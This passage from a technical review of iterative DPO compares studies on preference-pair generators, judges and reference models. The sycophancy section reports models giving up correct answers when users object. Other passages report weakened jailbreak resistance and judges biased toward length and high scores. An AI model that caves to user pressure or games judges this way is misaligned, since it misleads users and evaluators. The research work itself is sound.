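Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to see what made a pair useful. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's responses out of five. Results improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

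The quality of the chosen responses mattered up to about the policy's own level. Responses from the 1.5B model, which was far weaker than the policy, helped less than expected from the quality gap between them and the rejected responses. Responses from the 3B model, which was about as good as the policy, worked nearly as well as those from much larger models. DPO with the 3B model's responses also beat fine-tuning on responses from the 72B model.

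This seems to conflict with the finding by Pan and colleagues that better chosen responses matter much more than a wider gap. The results on the gap are easy to reconcile, since the gaps Pan and colleagues tested may all have been wide enough to be on the plateau, although they used a different scoring scale. The results on chosen quality are harder to reconcile. Pan and colleagues saw gains up to the best responses, but they measured them mostly on AlpacaEval, which may reward polish more than the broader set of benchmarks does.

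The threshold implies that a fixed pair of generators is useful for only a limited number of training rounds. The gap between the two generators stays the same, but a policy that keeps improving will eventually become much better than the model that writes the chosen answers.

Two of the 21 datasets made the policy worse. They paired the 72B model's responses with those of the 32B and 14B models, so both responses in each pair were much better than the policy's own. The probabilities of both fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour. This is a case of likelihood displacement, and it suggests that responses the policy would do well to imitate should not be used as the rejected ones.

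### Olmo 3

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3 32B to write the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B to write the rejected ones. They trained the Think version of Olmo 3, which reasons at length before answering, on pairs from up to 200,000 prompts. They filtered the chosen responses for problems but not the rejected ones, reasoning that a mistake in a rejected response might provide a useful contrast.

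They compared DPO with fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone, starting from a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model. AIME is a US mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 70.3 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses | 64.5 | 61.0 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
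| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered the policy's score on all ten benchmarks, even though Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on them and was much better than the policy. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that its responses were still weaker than the data the policy had already learned from. The experiment differs from the one on Tülu 3, where the model that wrote the chosen responses was no better than the policy. It shows that DPO can still get something useful from responses that no longer work for imitation, but it doesn't show that weak responses are enough.

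The gains carried over to the next stage of training. Reinforcement learning straight after fine-tuning raised the 7B model's average from 70.1 to 71.9. With DPO between the two stages, the average reached 74.1. These figures come from single evaluation runs. DPO also raised the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, so it did more than improve the success rate on problems the model could already solve.

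#### Adding judged pairs

For the Instruct version, which answers without long reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues also wanted pairs chosen by a judge. They first updated an older recipe with better generators and a better judge, GPT-4.1, but the new data brought no improvement over the old. They concluded that nearly all the generators were now so good that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. Self-rewarding models face much the same problem in later rounds.

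They solved this by making the rejected responses worse. They included responses from weak models in every set of candidates, then used the lowest-scoring candidate as the rejected response.

| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 51.9 |
| Older OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| Judged pairs, updated generators and judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models included | 56.3 |
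| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pairs | 60.4 |

The judged pairs and the Qwen3 pairs worked about equally well, and combining them worked better than using either alone. However, most of the gain comes from one benchmark, the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 with the Qwen3 pairs alone to 66.9 with the combination. Without that benchmark, the combination's lead over the Qwen3 pairs falls from 2.8 points to 1.0.

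The final dataset had about 125,000 pairs of each kind and 10,000 longer conversations. Larger models tend to write longer answers, so the researchers removed chat pairs whose two answers differed by more than 100 tokens. This filtering lowered some maths scores after DPO, but the resulting model wrote shorter answers and did better after reinforcement learning. The researchers also tuned the amount of data, because scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving after 75,000 to 100,000 pairs while AIME scores continued to rise.

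### Sycophancy from neutral data

A stronger model differs from a weaker one in more than quality. Geng and colleagues noticed that their best pair made the Tülu policy easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests), lowering its average resistance from 90.1% to 74.7%. They suspected that the model that wrote the chosen answers, Qwen 2.5 3B, had passed on its lower resistance, because it resisted fewer jailbreaks than the 1.5B model. This can't be the whole explanation, since resistance also fell, to 82.0%, with the Llama pair, in which the model that wrote the chosen answers was the more resistant of the two.

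The evidence is stronger for sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that the textbook gave a different answer. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

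For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning, 32% after DPO and 33% after reinforcement learning. Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage on each half of the data separately. The rate was 21% with the judged pairs and 38% with the Qwen3 pairs.

The same pattern appeared with Tülu 3. DPO on its original judged data lowered the rate from 11% to 7%. Keeping the prompts but replacing the responses with those of Qwen3 32B and 0.6B raised it to 27%, so the difference came from the responses, not the prompts.

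#### Predicting the rate from the two generators

If one model writes every chosen response and another every rejected one, the implicit reward that best explains the labels is the log-ratio of the probabilities the two models give to a response. Blank and colleagues reasoned that the log-ratio of the generators' sycophancy rates might therefore predict the policy's:

$$\ln \frac{s_{\text{chosen}}}{s_{\text{rejected}}}$$

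They trained 15 new policies on responses from different pairs of Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. The log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the policies' sycophancy rates. The table shows some of the pairs, with rates in per cent. The policy's sycophancy rate before DPO was 12.5%.

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen generator | Rejected generator | Log-ratio | Policy after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
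| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 32B over 14B | 13.6 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 15.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 0.5 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3 | 6.7 | −0.2 | 24.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | −0.5 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6 | 13.6 | −3.1 | 0.6 |

Qwen3 32B, which generated the chosen answers, was hardly more sycophantic than the policy before training, yet the trained policy's rate of sycophancy was almost three times Qwen3 32B's. As in the headings experiment, the policy moved in the direction of the difference between the paired answers and far overshot the model that generated the chosen ones.

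Larger models are often more sycophantic, so it is hard to separate the effect of sycophancy from that of size. The OLMo 2 pairs help because their smaller model is more sycophantic, and the policy's sycophancy rate rose when that model wrote the chosen responses. But when Qwen3 14B was paired with 4B, the policy's rate doubled even though the model that wrote the chosen responses was slightly less sycophantic than the one that wrote the rejected responses. Some other difference between larger and smaller models probably contributes.

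#### Reversing the labels

When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, training the policy to favour Qwen3 0.6B's responses over Qwen3 32B's, the sycophancy rate fell to 0.6%. The same responses could therefore raise or lower sycophancy, depending only on which were labelled as preferred.

The reversed policy's accuracy on the full question set fell from 56% to 39%, partly because 21% of its answers contained no readable choice. It held firm when the user simply objected, but gave way 82% of the time when the user named a particular wrong option.

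DPO made almost no difference on this harsher test: the policy from before DPO gave way to such prompts 97.5% of the time, and the official DPO model 96.7%. The main test also cannot distinguish sycophancy from a general readiness to reconsider, because the user is always wrong. That readiness would be helpful when the model's first answer was a mistake.

#### Other losses and filtering

The effect also appears with objectives other than DPO. Blank and colleagues trained the same model on the full Olmo 3 data with six others that learn from good and bad responses: KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of APO. The rates were between 32% and 45%. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone gave 21%, so the rejected responses accounted for over half of the increase under DPO.

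The data does not seem to contain any offending examples that could be removed to fix the problem. Only 4% of it was conversations with more than one turn. In 11 of these the user corrected a fact, and none showed the model caving in. A language model judge found agreement with the user's views in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

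Blank and colleagues then compared the change in the model's internal activity caused by DPO with the difference in activity between the two responses in each training pair, and removed the pairs that matched best. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs this way had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, but here removing 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy. They also used a second method to look for the most sycophantic pairs, but with Olmo 3's settings, training on its top 25,000 pairs produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random ones.

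This is probably because the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Random samples of 10,000 Qwen3 pairs raised the rate only to 14%, but 50,000 raised it to 27% and 75,000 to 31%. A trainer would have to discard most of the data to prevent the effect. Blank and colleagues instead recommend choosing generators with similar sycophancy rates, for example by having a judge select from a large pool. For Olmo 3 this involves a trade-off, because the mixture with the best benchmark average was more sycophantic than the judged pairs alone.

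### How style gives away the label

Curci and colleagues give a formula for how well any habit that differs between the two generators predicts the label. Let *p* be the share of a generator's responses that have some feature, such as bullet points. Guessing from that feature alone, with a coin toss when both responses have it or neither does, identifies the chosen response with an accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\big| p_{\text{chosen}} - p_{\text{rejected}} \big|$$

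Suppose the stronger model uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the weaker one in 30%. Only the chosen response has them in 49% of pairs, and only the rejected one does in 9%. The other 42% are ties, and guessing gets half of those right. Picking the response with bullet points, and guessing when there is a tie, is therefore right for 49% + 21% = 70% of pairs. A larger dataset will not reduce this accuracy.

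An average over the whole dataset can hide the problem. If the stronger model uses bullet points in 90% of maths answers and 10% of coding answers, and the weaker model does the opposite, bullet points don't predict which response was chosen across an equal mixture of the two subjects. But within each subject, their presence or absence identifies the chosen response 90% of the time, and a policy can easily distinguish maths from code.

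Drawing pairs from a pool of models can cancel out differences in style between chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answer has more bullet points in half the pairs and fewer by the same amount in the other half, the accuracy of picking it by bullet count falls back to 50%. Pooling does not remove habits that good models share, such as writing longer answers.

#### Single pairs against a judged pool

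To test the effect on training, Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset from the OLMo 2 project, in which many models wrote the responses and a language model judged them. They kept the prompts and replaced the responses with those of Qwen3 4B and 0.6B. Across six policies with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, DPO raised the benchmark average by 2.2 points on the original data and lowered it by 0.4 points on the Qwen3 pairs.

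Policies trained on single-pair data ranked about 27% more of the training pairs correctly than policies trained on the judged pool, but did no better on the benchmarks. Curci and colleagues take this as a sign that the single-pair policies learned the generators' habits instead of quality.

Response length was an obvious clue to which response was chosen. Qwen3 4B wrote the longer response in 82% of pairs, while in the judged pool the chosen response was longer in 55%. Two OLMo 2 pairs had no such length bias, but other features still revealed the label. On maths problems, a simple classifier that used only formatting, such as bold text and the symbols around the final answer, separated chosen from rejected responses fairly well for one pair of models and perfectly for another.

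This does not prove that style caused the poor results. A strong model's answers also differ from a weak model's in quality, so the policies could have ranked more pairs correctly just because that difference was more consistent. Curci and colleagues did not train on pairs with the style differences removed, because the relevant features vary too much between subjects.

#### More generators without a judge

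They instead tested whether a wider range of generators would help. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and drew the chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one. The table shows the change in average benchmark score for four policies.

| Policy | Judged pool | Average of five single pairs | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
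| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The wider range helped three of the four policies, though it recovered less than half of the judged pool's advantage. Most of the benefit was in following instructions. Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.1 points on IFEval but lost 3.1 on GSM8K.

Diversity may explain only part of the gain, because most of the nine generators were not in the original single pairs. A closer comparison mixed seven generators, taken mainly from those pairs. The average gain over the four policies was 0.65 points, compared with 0.42 for the single pairs and 1.01 for the nine generators. The large models still wrote all the chosen responses in the seven-generator mixture, so any features common to large models' responses would have remained.

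### Why the results disagree

Results conflict most sharply for two models from the same family, OLMo 2 7B and 1B. Starting from the 7B model after supervised fine-tuning, Geng and colleagues raised the average score from 50.0 to 55.0 by pairing answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, slightly more than the 54.8 from OLMo 2's judged data. With the 1B version, Curci and colleagues gained 4.8 points from judged data, but their five single model pairs changed the average by only −0.9 to +0.7 points.

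The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain this. Both teams used IFEval, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a test of harder maths problems, and Geng and colleagues improved the Tülu policy by 7 to 11 points on these four.

Differences in the policies probably explain some of it. Most of the policies Curci and colleagues trained were finished chat models, which may have had less to learn from such pairs. The earlier tests on finished Llama models also showed gains of only 0.4 to 1.2 points. But OLMo 2 1B was not a finished model, so its poor results need another explanation. It was small, and for some pairs, such as Gemma 2 27B over 9B, both generators were far stronger than the policy. Pairs like this also harmed the Tülu policy.

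The generators differed too. In the best Qwen 2.5 pairs, the chosen responses were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777), perhaps because the weaker model sometimes repeated itself until it reached its length limit. These pairs were therefore less likely than the Qwen3 pairs to teach a model simply to write longer answers. Olmo 3 used Qwen3 pairs successfully, but it filtered the chat pairs by length and, in the final Instruct data, included an equal number of judged pairs.

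Training settings may also matter. Curci and colleagues found that a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ often damaged policies trained on single pairs, and they had to search for much lower rates. Blank and colleagues used the same rate, following the Olmo 3 recipe, without a general loss of accuracy when the larger Qwen3 model wrote the chosen responses. Training the 1B and 7B versions of OLMo 2 on the same Qwen 2.5 pairs, with the learning rate tuned separately for each, would show whether the policy or the generators caused the different results.

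## Choosing the judge

Most repeated DPO relies on a judge, although pairs labelled by model size don't need one. The judge's task gets harder as the policy improves, because once both responses answer the question fully, the judge has to spot a small factual error or decide which explanation is clearer.

### Ties on a five-point scale

Self-rewarding methods use a five-point scale on which any competent answer gets most of the points, which leaves few points to separate a good answer from a better one.

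Suppose a judge gives the better of two responses a 5 in 90% of its attempts and the worse one a 5 in 80%, and otherwise gives a 4. The table shows what happens to 100 such pairs, depending on how many scores the trainers average for each response.

| Scores per response | Tied and dropped | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 18 | 8 |
| 11 | 20 | 64 | 16 |

If the judge scores each response once, most pairs tie, and 31% of the rest get the wrong label. Averaging 11 scores per response recovers most of the tied pairs and reduces the error rate to 20%. But if two responses are equally good, and each gets a 5 in 90% of attempts, their averages still differ in 70% of pairs, purely by chance.

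Ties are common. In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences. (This IPO stands for Implicit Preference Optimization and is unrelated to the IPO loss.) With the five-point prompt, the models picked the better response in 17% to 50% of pairs. Random guessing would get half right, but the models often gave both responses the same score, which counts as a miss.

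The same models did much better when the prompt asked whether a response was acceptable and the score was the probability of the answer "Yes". Their accuracy on RewardBench rose to between 60% and 78%. The probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so exact ties are rare. For a request to write a Fibonacci function, one model scored correct code 0.67 and code with a single wrong value 0.35.

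However, a judge's accuracy depends on how the question is worded. When Garg and colleagues used prompts meant for other subjects, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 78% to 58%. Every pair in RewardBench also has a known better answer, so these results are weak evidence of how well a model judges answers that are almost equally good.

### Length, format and the judge's own style

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, measured how a judge's preference for long answers affects training and corrected for it when choosing the pairs. They treated all scores near the top of the range as equal and used the shortest of those responses as the chosen one. They used the longest response near the bottom of the range as the rejected one.

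A setting called ρ determines how close a response's score must be to the highest or lowest score for the response to qualify. If the scores for a prompt run from 3 to 5 and ρ is 0.1, the chosen response is the shortest that scores at least 4.8, and the rejected one is the longest that scores at most 3.2. The table shows the effect on the fourth round of self-rewarding training with Llama 3 8B Instruct.

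| | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 3 | 34.59 | 34.87 | 1,967 |
| Round 4, no correction | 36.11 | 34.68 | 2,063 |
| Round 4, ρ = 0.1 | 35.37 | 35.49 | 2,005 |
| Round 4, ρ = 0.3 | 31.95 | 35.83 | 1,806 |

Without the correction, the plain win rate rose by 1.5 points while the length-controlled rate fell slightly, so the gain came mostly from longer answers. A ρ of 0.3 had the opposite effect. Answers became shorter and won less often, but the length-controlled rate rose slightly.

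Even a slight preference for a certain format could have a large effect, because DPO can exaggerate small differences, as it did with bold headings.

A judge's preference for its own style should matter less in ordinary self-rewarding, where the policy writes both responses in that style. It could matter more with anchored rejection, where the current model compares its own responses with the initial model's and may score its own higher just because they are familiar.

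### Training the judge as well as the policy

Ordinary self-rewarding trains the model to answer but not to judge. Meta-Rewarding, the method Wu and colleagues propose, adds preference pairs made of judgements:

1. The model writes seven responses to a prompt and scores each one 11 times, explaining its reasons.
2. For the response with the most varied scores, the model compares the judgements two at a time and decides which applies the scoring rules more accurately. In this role it is called the meta-judge.
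3. Each comparison runs in both orders, to reduce any bias towards the judgement shown first.
4. A rating system similar to the one for chess players turns the results into a score for each judgement. The best and worst judgements form a pair.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs of judgements together with the usual pairs of responses.

The experiment had four rounds of 5,000 prompts each and used pairs of judgements only in the first two. The baseline was self-rewarding with the same length correction. The last two rows of the table show how often GPT-4 agreed with each model's choice of the best and worst of seven responses.

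| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate, self-rewarding | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Length-controlled win rate, Meta-Rewarding | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | 24.2 | 23.2 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding | 24.2 | 25.1 | 27.4 | 27.6 | 29.1 |
| Agreement with GPT-4, self-rewarding | 61.7 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 61.1 | 64.4 |
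| Agreement with GPT-4, Meta-Rewarding | 61.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 64.5 |

On AlpacaEval, Meta-Rewarding finished 3.9 points ahead of a baseline that had no training in judging. Its 1.8-point lead on Arena-Hard was within the margin of error. It is not clear that better judging was the reason for the lead. Meta-Rewarding agreed with GPT-4 more often than the baseline did in the first three rounds, but the baseline had caught up by the fourth. On a separate set of 170 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled, Meta-Rewarding's final agreement was 57.4% and the baseline's was 53.0%, a difference of about eight pairs. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the gain did not last.

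Training the judge also created new biases. After one round, the meta-judge favoured the judgement with the higher score in 98% of comparisons, up from 63%. When two judgements gave the same score, it picked the one shown first 88% of the time, up from 48%.

The judge learned from these choices to give higher scores. Its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 in two rounds, even though it scored responses from the same untrained model each time. Higher scores make ties more likely, but the judge also began to give scores such as 4.75, against its instructions. These scores helped to separate good responses. Wu and colleagues list the bias towards high scores and the position bias among the method's main limitations.

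### Comparing the judgements of successive models

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses disagreement between successive models as a sign that labels are unreliable. The team designed the method for models with about 7 billion parameters. They found that models of this size judged poorly when given a scoring prompt, so they rank responses by implicit reward, with the initial model as the reference.

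In each round, the policy writes five responses to every prompt, and both the current model and the previous one rank them. The consistency rate, *c*, is the share of response pairs that the two models put in the same order. If their rankings differ only in swapping the top two responses, they agree on nine of the ten pairs, and *c* is 0.9. The loss is then

$$c \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{chosen over rejected}) + (1-c) \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{rejected over chosen})$$

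For a single pair, this loss is lowest when the margin is log(*c*/(1 − *c*)), which is 2.2 when *c* is 0.9 and 0.4 when *c* is 0.6. When *c* is 0.5, the two models agree no more than chance and the best margin is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the pair.

CREAM averages *c* over all prompts and applies the result to every pair. When many pairs are disputed, this makes the whole round more cautious, without treating the disputed pairs differently from the rest.

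The researchers trained Llama 3 for five rounds and tested it on four sets of multiple-choice questions and on GSM8K. The table gives its average accuracy.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |

Ordinary self-rewarding lost 12 points after its first round. CREAM peaked in the third round and then lost less than one point, so it was much better at limiting losses than at sustaining gains.

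With an outside reward model that was helped by the known answers to the test tasks' training questions, Llama 3 scored 82.12 after two rounds, slightly below its score with CREAM. The outside reward model improved the weaker Llama 2 far more than CREAM did, raising its average from 49.35 to 59.35 after two rounds, compared with 50.51 for CREAM. Ordinary self-rewarding lowered the average to 40.08. Comparing successive models cannot reveal an error that both make, and a weak model probably makes many such errors.

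Some of the results are hard to explain. The paper's appendix gives an average *c* of 0.39 for the first round. A value below 0.5 puts more weight on the reversed labels, so training should push the policy against its own judgements, yet the model improved. (The main text gives 0.73 for what appears to be the same comparison.) A fixed *c*, chosen by searching over five values, gave an average of 81.29 after two rounds, compared with 83.37 for CREAM. That gap is large given that CREAM also uses a single *c* per round.

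### Outside judges

An outside judge does not change with the policy, so it avoids the feedback loop of self-rewarding, but its own biases can still do harm. Wu and colleagues used Starling-RM-34B, a 34-billion-parameter reward model, to choose the response pairs for the first round. The length-controlled win rate fell from 25.5% to 24.6%, but rose to 27.9% when the 8-billion-parameter policy judged its own responses. They suspect the reward model favoured long answers.

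Wang and colleagues tested outside judges with Temporal Self-Rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the policy's own scores with scores from the 6- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Auto-J, a language model trained to evaluate responses.

| Judge | Round | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 1 | 19.07 | 20.48 | 11.3 |
| The policy itself | 2 | 29.44 | 27.94 | 14.6 |
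| Auto-J 6B | 1 | 24.47 | 22.67 | 10.7 |
| Auto-J 6B | 2 | 28.57 | 22.30 | 15.2 |
| Auto-J 13B | 1 | 31.30 | 26.61 | 14.7 |
| Auto-J 13B | 2 | 35.40 | 19.87 | 22.4 |

By plain win rate and Arena-Hard score, the 6B judge did about as well as self-judging after two rounds, and the 13B judge did better. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that self-judging may have no advantage when a stronger judge is available.

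The length-controlled win rates support a different conclusion. Self-judging had the highest rate, at 27.94%, and the second round with the 13B judge lowered the rate by 6.7 points, even though it raised the plain win rate by 4.1 points.

The likely explanation is that the 13B judge favoured long answers, and the policy learned to write them. After the second round, the plain win rate exceeded the length-controlled rate by 15.5 points with the 13B judge, 6.3 points with the 6B judge and 1.5 points with self-judging. The MT-Bench score also slipped, from 5.78 to 5.69. The Arena-Hard score rose sharply, but it is not corrected for length. Wang and colleagues do not report answer lengths for these runs, so this explanation remains an inference.

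Anchored rejection is probably not the only cause, because a milder version of the pattern appeared without it. In the fourth round of ordinary self-rewarding with the 13B judge, the plain win rate rose from 28.07% to 28.94% while the length-controlled rate fell from 21.43% to 19.59%. Anchoring may make this pattern develop faster if the initial model's answers are shorter.

### Checking answers against a key

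For problems with a known answer, a program can judge the responses. Length and style do not affect its judgments, and its criteria stay the same as the policy changes. However, it usually checks only the final answer, so it will accept faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used this method to train Llama 2 70B Chat on about 7,500 GSM8K problems. In each round, the policy wrote 30 solutions to every problem, and the researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. They also added a likelihood term to the DPO loss, which raised accuracy after the first round from 61.8% to 73.1%.

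Accuracy rose over four rounds from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and then 81.6%. New responses accounted for part of the rise, since doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%. But the gain per round shrank from 17.5 points to 0.5, even though the labels were as reliable in the last round as in the first.

One reason may be a shortage of wrong answers. A policy that solves a problem 80% of the time will almost always make at least one mistake in 30 attempts. At 95%, the chance that all 30 solutions are correct is 21%, and at 99% it is 74%. Pang and colleagues had to drop problems with no incorrect solutions, and in the last two rounds they raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 to get more mistakes. They also used the same problems in every round, which may have limited the gains.

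Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, ran six rounds of DPO on Qwen 2.5 Math 7B with 8,000 harder problems. Progress had almost stopped after three rounds at a temperature of 0.7, so they raised the temperature to 1.0 and then 1.2, and the model improved further. Over the six rounds, its average on five maths benchmarks rose from 32.0 to 48.2. Two reinforcement learning methods that started from the same model and used the same amount of data scored 48.8 and 47.7. DPO took about a day on four GPUs, while the better of the other two runs took a day and a half on 32 GPUs of a more powerful type.

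The policy must also be capable enough to learn from accurate labels. In a separate test, one round of DPO with answer checking raised Qwen 2.5 7B's average score on four maths benchmarks from 56.7 to 63.0, but raised Llama 3.1 8B's only from 25.4 to 25.7.

#### A reward model that learns from new responses

Tu and colleagues also tried updating an outside judge in every round. The judge was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and they used the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. After each round, they had DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, label the steps in the policy's latest solutions, and they trained the reward model on those labels. This took about 7,500 requests to DeepSeek-V3 per round.

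The policy's average on the four benchmarks rose from 62.7 after the first round to 65.8 after the third, and the reward model got better at finding mistakes. There was no comparison run with a fixed reward model, so it is unclear how much updating the reward model helped the policy.

A reward model can also be combined with an answer key. In a single round with Qwen 2.5 7B, using the process reward model alone gave an average of 62.8. Adding pairs in which the rejected response was a wrong answer with a high reward score raised the average to 64.0. These pairs train the policy to avoid errors that the reward model misses. The gain is small, but the extra pairs require no new responses.

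### What a stronger judge can repair

A stronger judge can correct wrong labels and supply missing ones. If one response is better but both score 5, a more discerning judge or a finer scale can separate them and recover the preference pair. In the Llama 2 results, the same model lost nine points with its own labels and gained ten with an outside judge's.

No judge can create a difference between responses that are equally good. If all 30 solutions to a problem are correct, a perfect checker has nothing to reject. A judge that must still pick a winner will choose at random or by length and style. Olmo 3 ran into this problem even with a stronger judge, and had to add responses from weaker models.

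Trainers can find out whether the judge is too weak or the responses are too similar by giving a sample of tied or doubtful pairs to a much stronger judge, showing each pair in both orders. If the stronger judge consistently picks the same response, the original judge is too weak. If its choice changes with the order, or it rates the two as equal, the policy probably needs to produce more varied responses.

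## Choosing the reference model and the pairs for a new round

Besides a judge, each new round needs a reference model and a rule for turning scored responses into pairs. The reference model affects how far the policy can move over several rounds. The pairing rule matters most when the policy's responses are nearly equal in quality.

### Original, latest or mixed reference

Suppose 73% of judges prefer the chosen kind of response and β is 0.1. Training settles at a margin of 1, which means a difference of 10 between the two log-ratios. The table shows one such pair over two rounds, each using the latest policy as its reference.

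| | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's log-probability | −40 | −38 | |
| Log-probability after round 1 | −38 | −46 | |
| Log-probability after round 2 | −36 | −54 | |
| Final log-ratio, against the round 1 model | 2 | −8 | 10 |
| Final log-ratio, against the original model | 4 | −16 | 20 |

The loss in the second round measures a difference of only 10, although the policy is now 20 away from the original model. After ten such rounds, the policy would be 100 away, but the loss would not have penalised any round more than the first.

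If the original model stays as the reference, the margin is already 1 when the second round starts, so the policy stays at 10. If the reference is halfway between the original model and the latest policy in log-probability, the margin starts at 0.5 and the policy moves to 15. Repeating this mixture in every later round brings the total towards 20, or towards 100 if the reference is 90% latest policy. The drift has no such limit when the latest policy fully replaces the reference each round.

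A fixed reference can also stop the policy from learning late in training. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which studies models that take images as input, describes late stages in which the original model gives the chosen response almost no probability. Once the policy learns to write that response, the margin becomes very large and learning stops. For example, with a β of 0.1, a difference of 50 between the log-ratios gives a margin of 5 and a weight of only 0.007. This holds back a useful change if the labels are right, but limits the damage if they are wrong.

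### Earlier ways of updating the reference

In *sDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) updated the reference model without collecting new responses. They split existing preference data into chunks and trained on one chunk at a time. The model trained on each chunk became both the starting point and the reference for the next.

"sDPO: Don't Use Your Data All at Once" describes training the 10.7-billion-parameter SOLAR model on about 12,000 pairs from OpenOrca and then about 60,000 from UltraFeedback. The model averaged 74.31 on four multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 72.67 for DPO on all the data at once. But dividing the data into chunks at random gave an average of 72.56, so updating the reference model between chunks did not help by itself. The gain came from the order, which started with the dataset whose preferences the starting model already shared. With only two datasets, the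 gain could also come from finishing on UltraFeedback alone.

Updating the reference model to the newly trained one is riskier when the next round reuses the same pairs. On UltraFeedback, the original model's log-probability for the chosen response was on average 38.6 lower than for the rejected one. After training on those pairs, the model's log-probability for the chosen response was on average 84.4 higher, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. If that trained model became the reference for another pass over the pairs, DPO would widen the difference further.

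Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference during a single DPO run. Their method, TR-DPO, has two versions. The hard version copies the policy into the reference every few hundred steps. The soft version moves the reference's parameters part of the way towards the policy's at every step:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow a\,\theta + (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

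TR-DPO updates the reference model during training to counter likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the chosen response falls. As the margin grows, the loss flattens, and Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this makes the fall hard to reverse. Updating the reference brings the margin back towards zero and restores the loss's slope. In a small artificial problem, ordinary DPO moved probability to responses outside the data, while TR-DPO moved it away from them.

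With Pythia 6.9B, TR-DPO improved the win rate for Reddit summaries by 8.4%. On general chat benchmarks, it raised Llama 3 8B's win rate by 9.5 points. On the smaller Pythia 2.8B, the soft version worked best with *a* between 0.5 and 0.6. At 0.6, the reference from five steps earlier has a weight of only 1%, so the reference is almost the current policy. Mainly the learning rate and the length of the run then keep the policy close to the original model.

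### Merging past models

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, build each new reference from all the models so far. They average the models' parameters, with a learned weight for each model:

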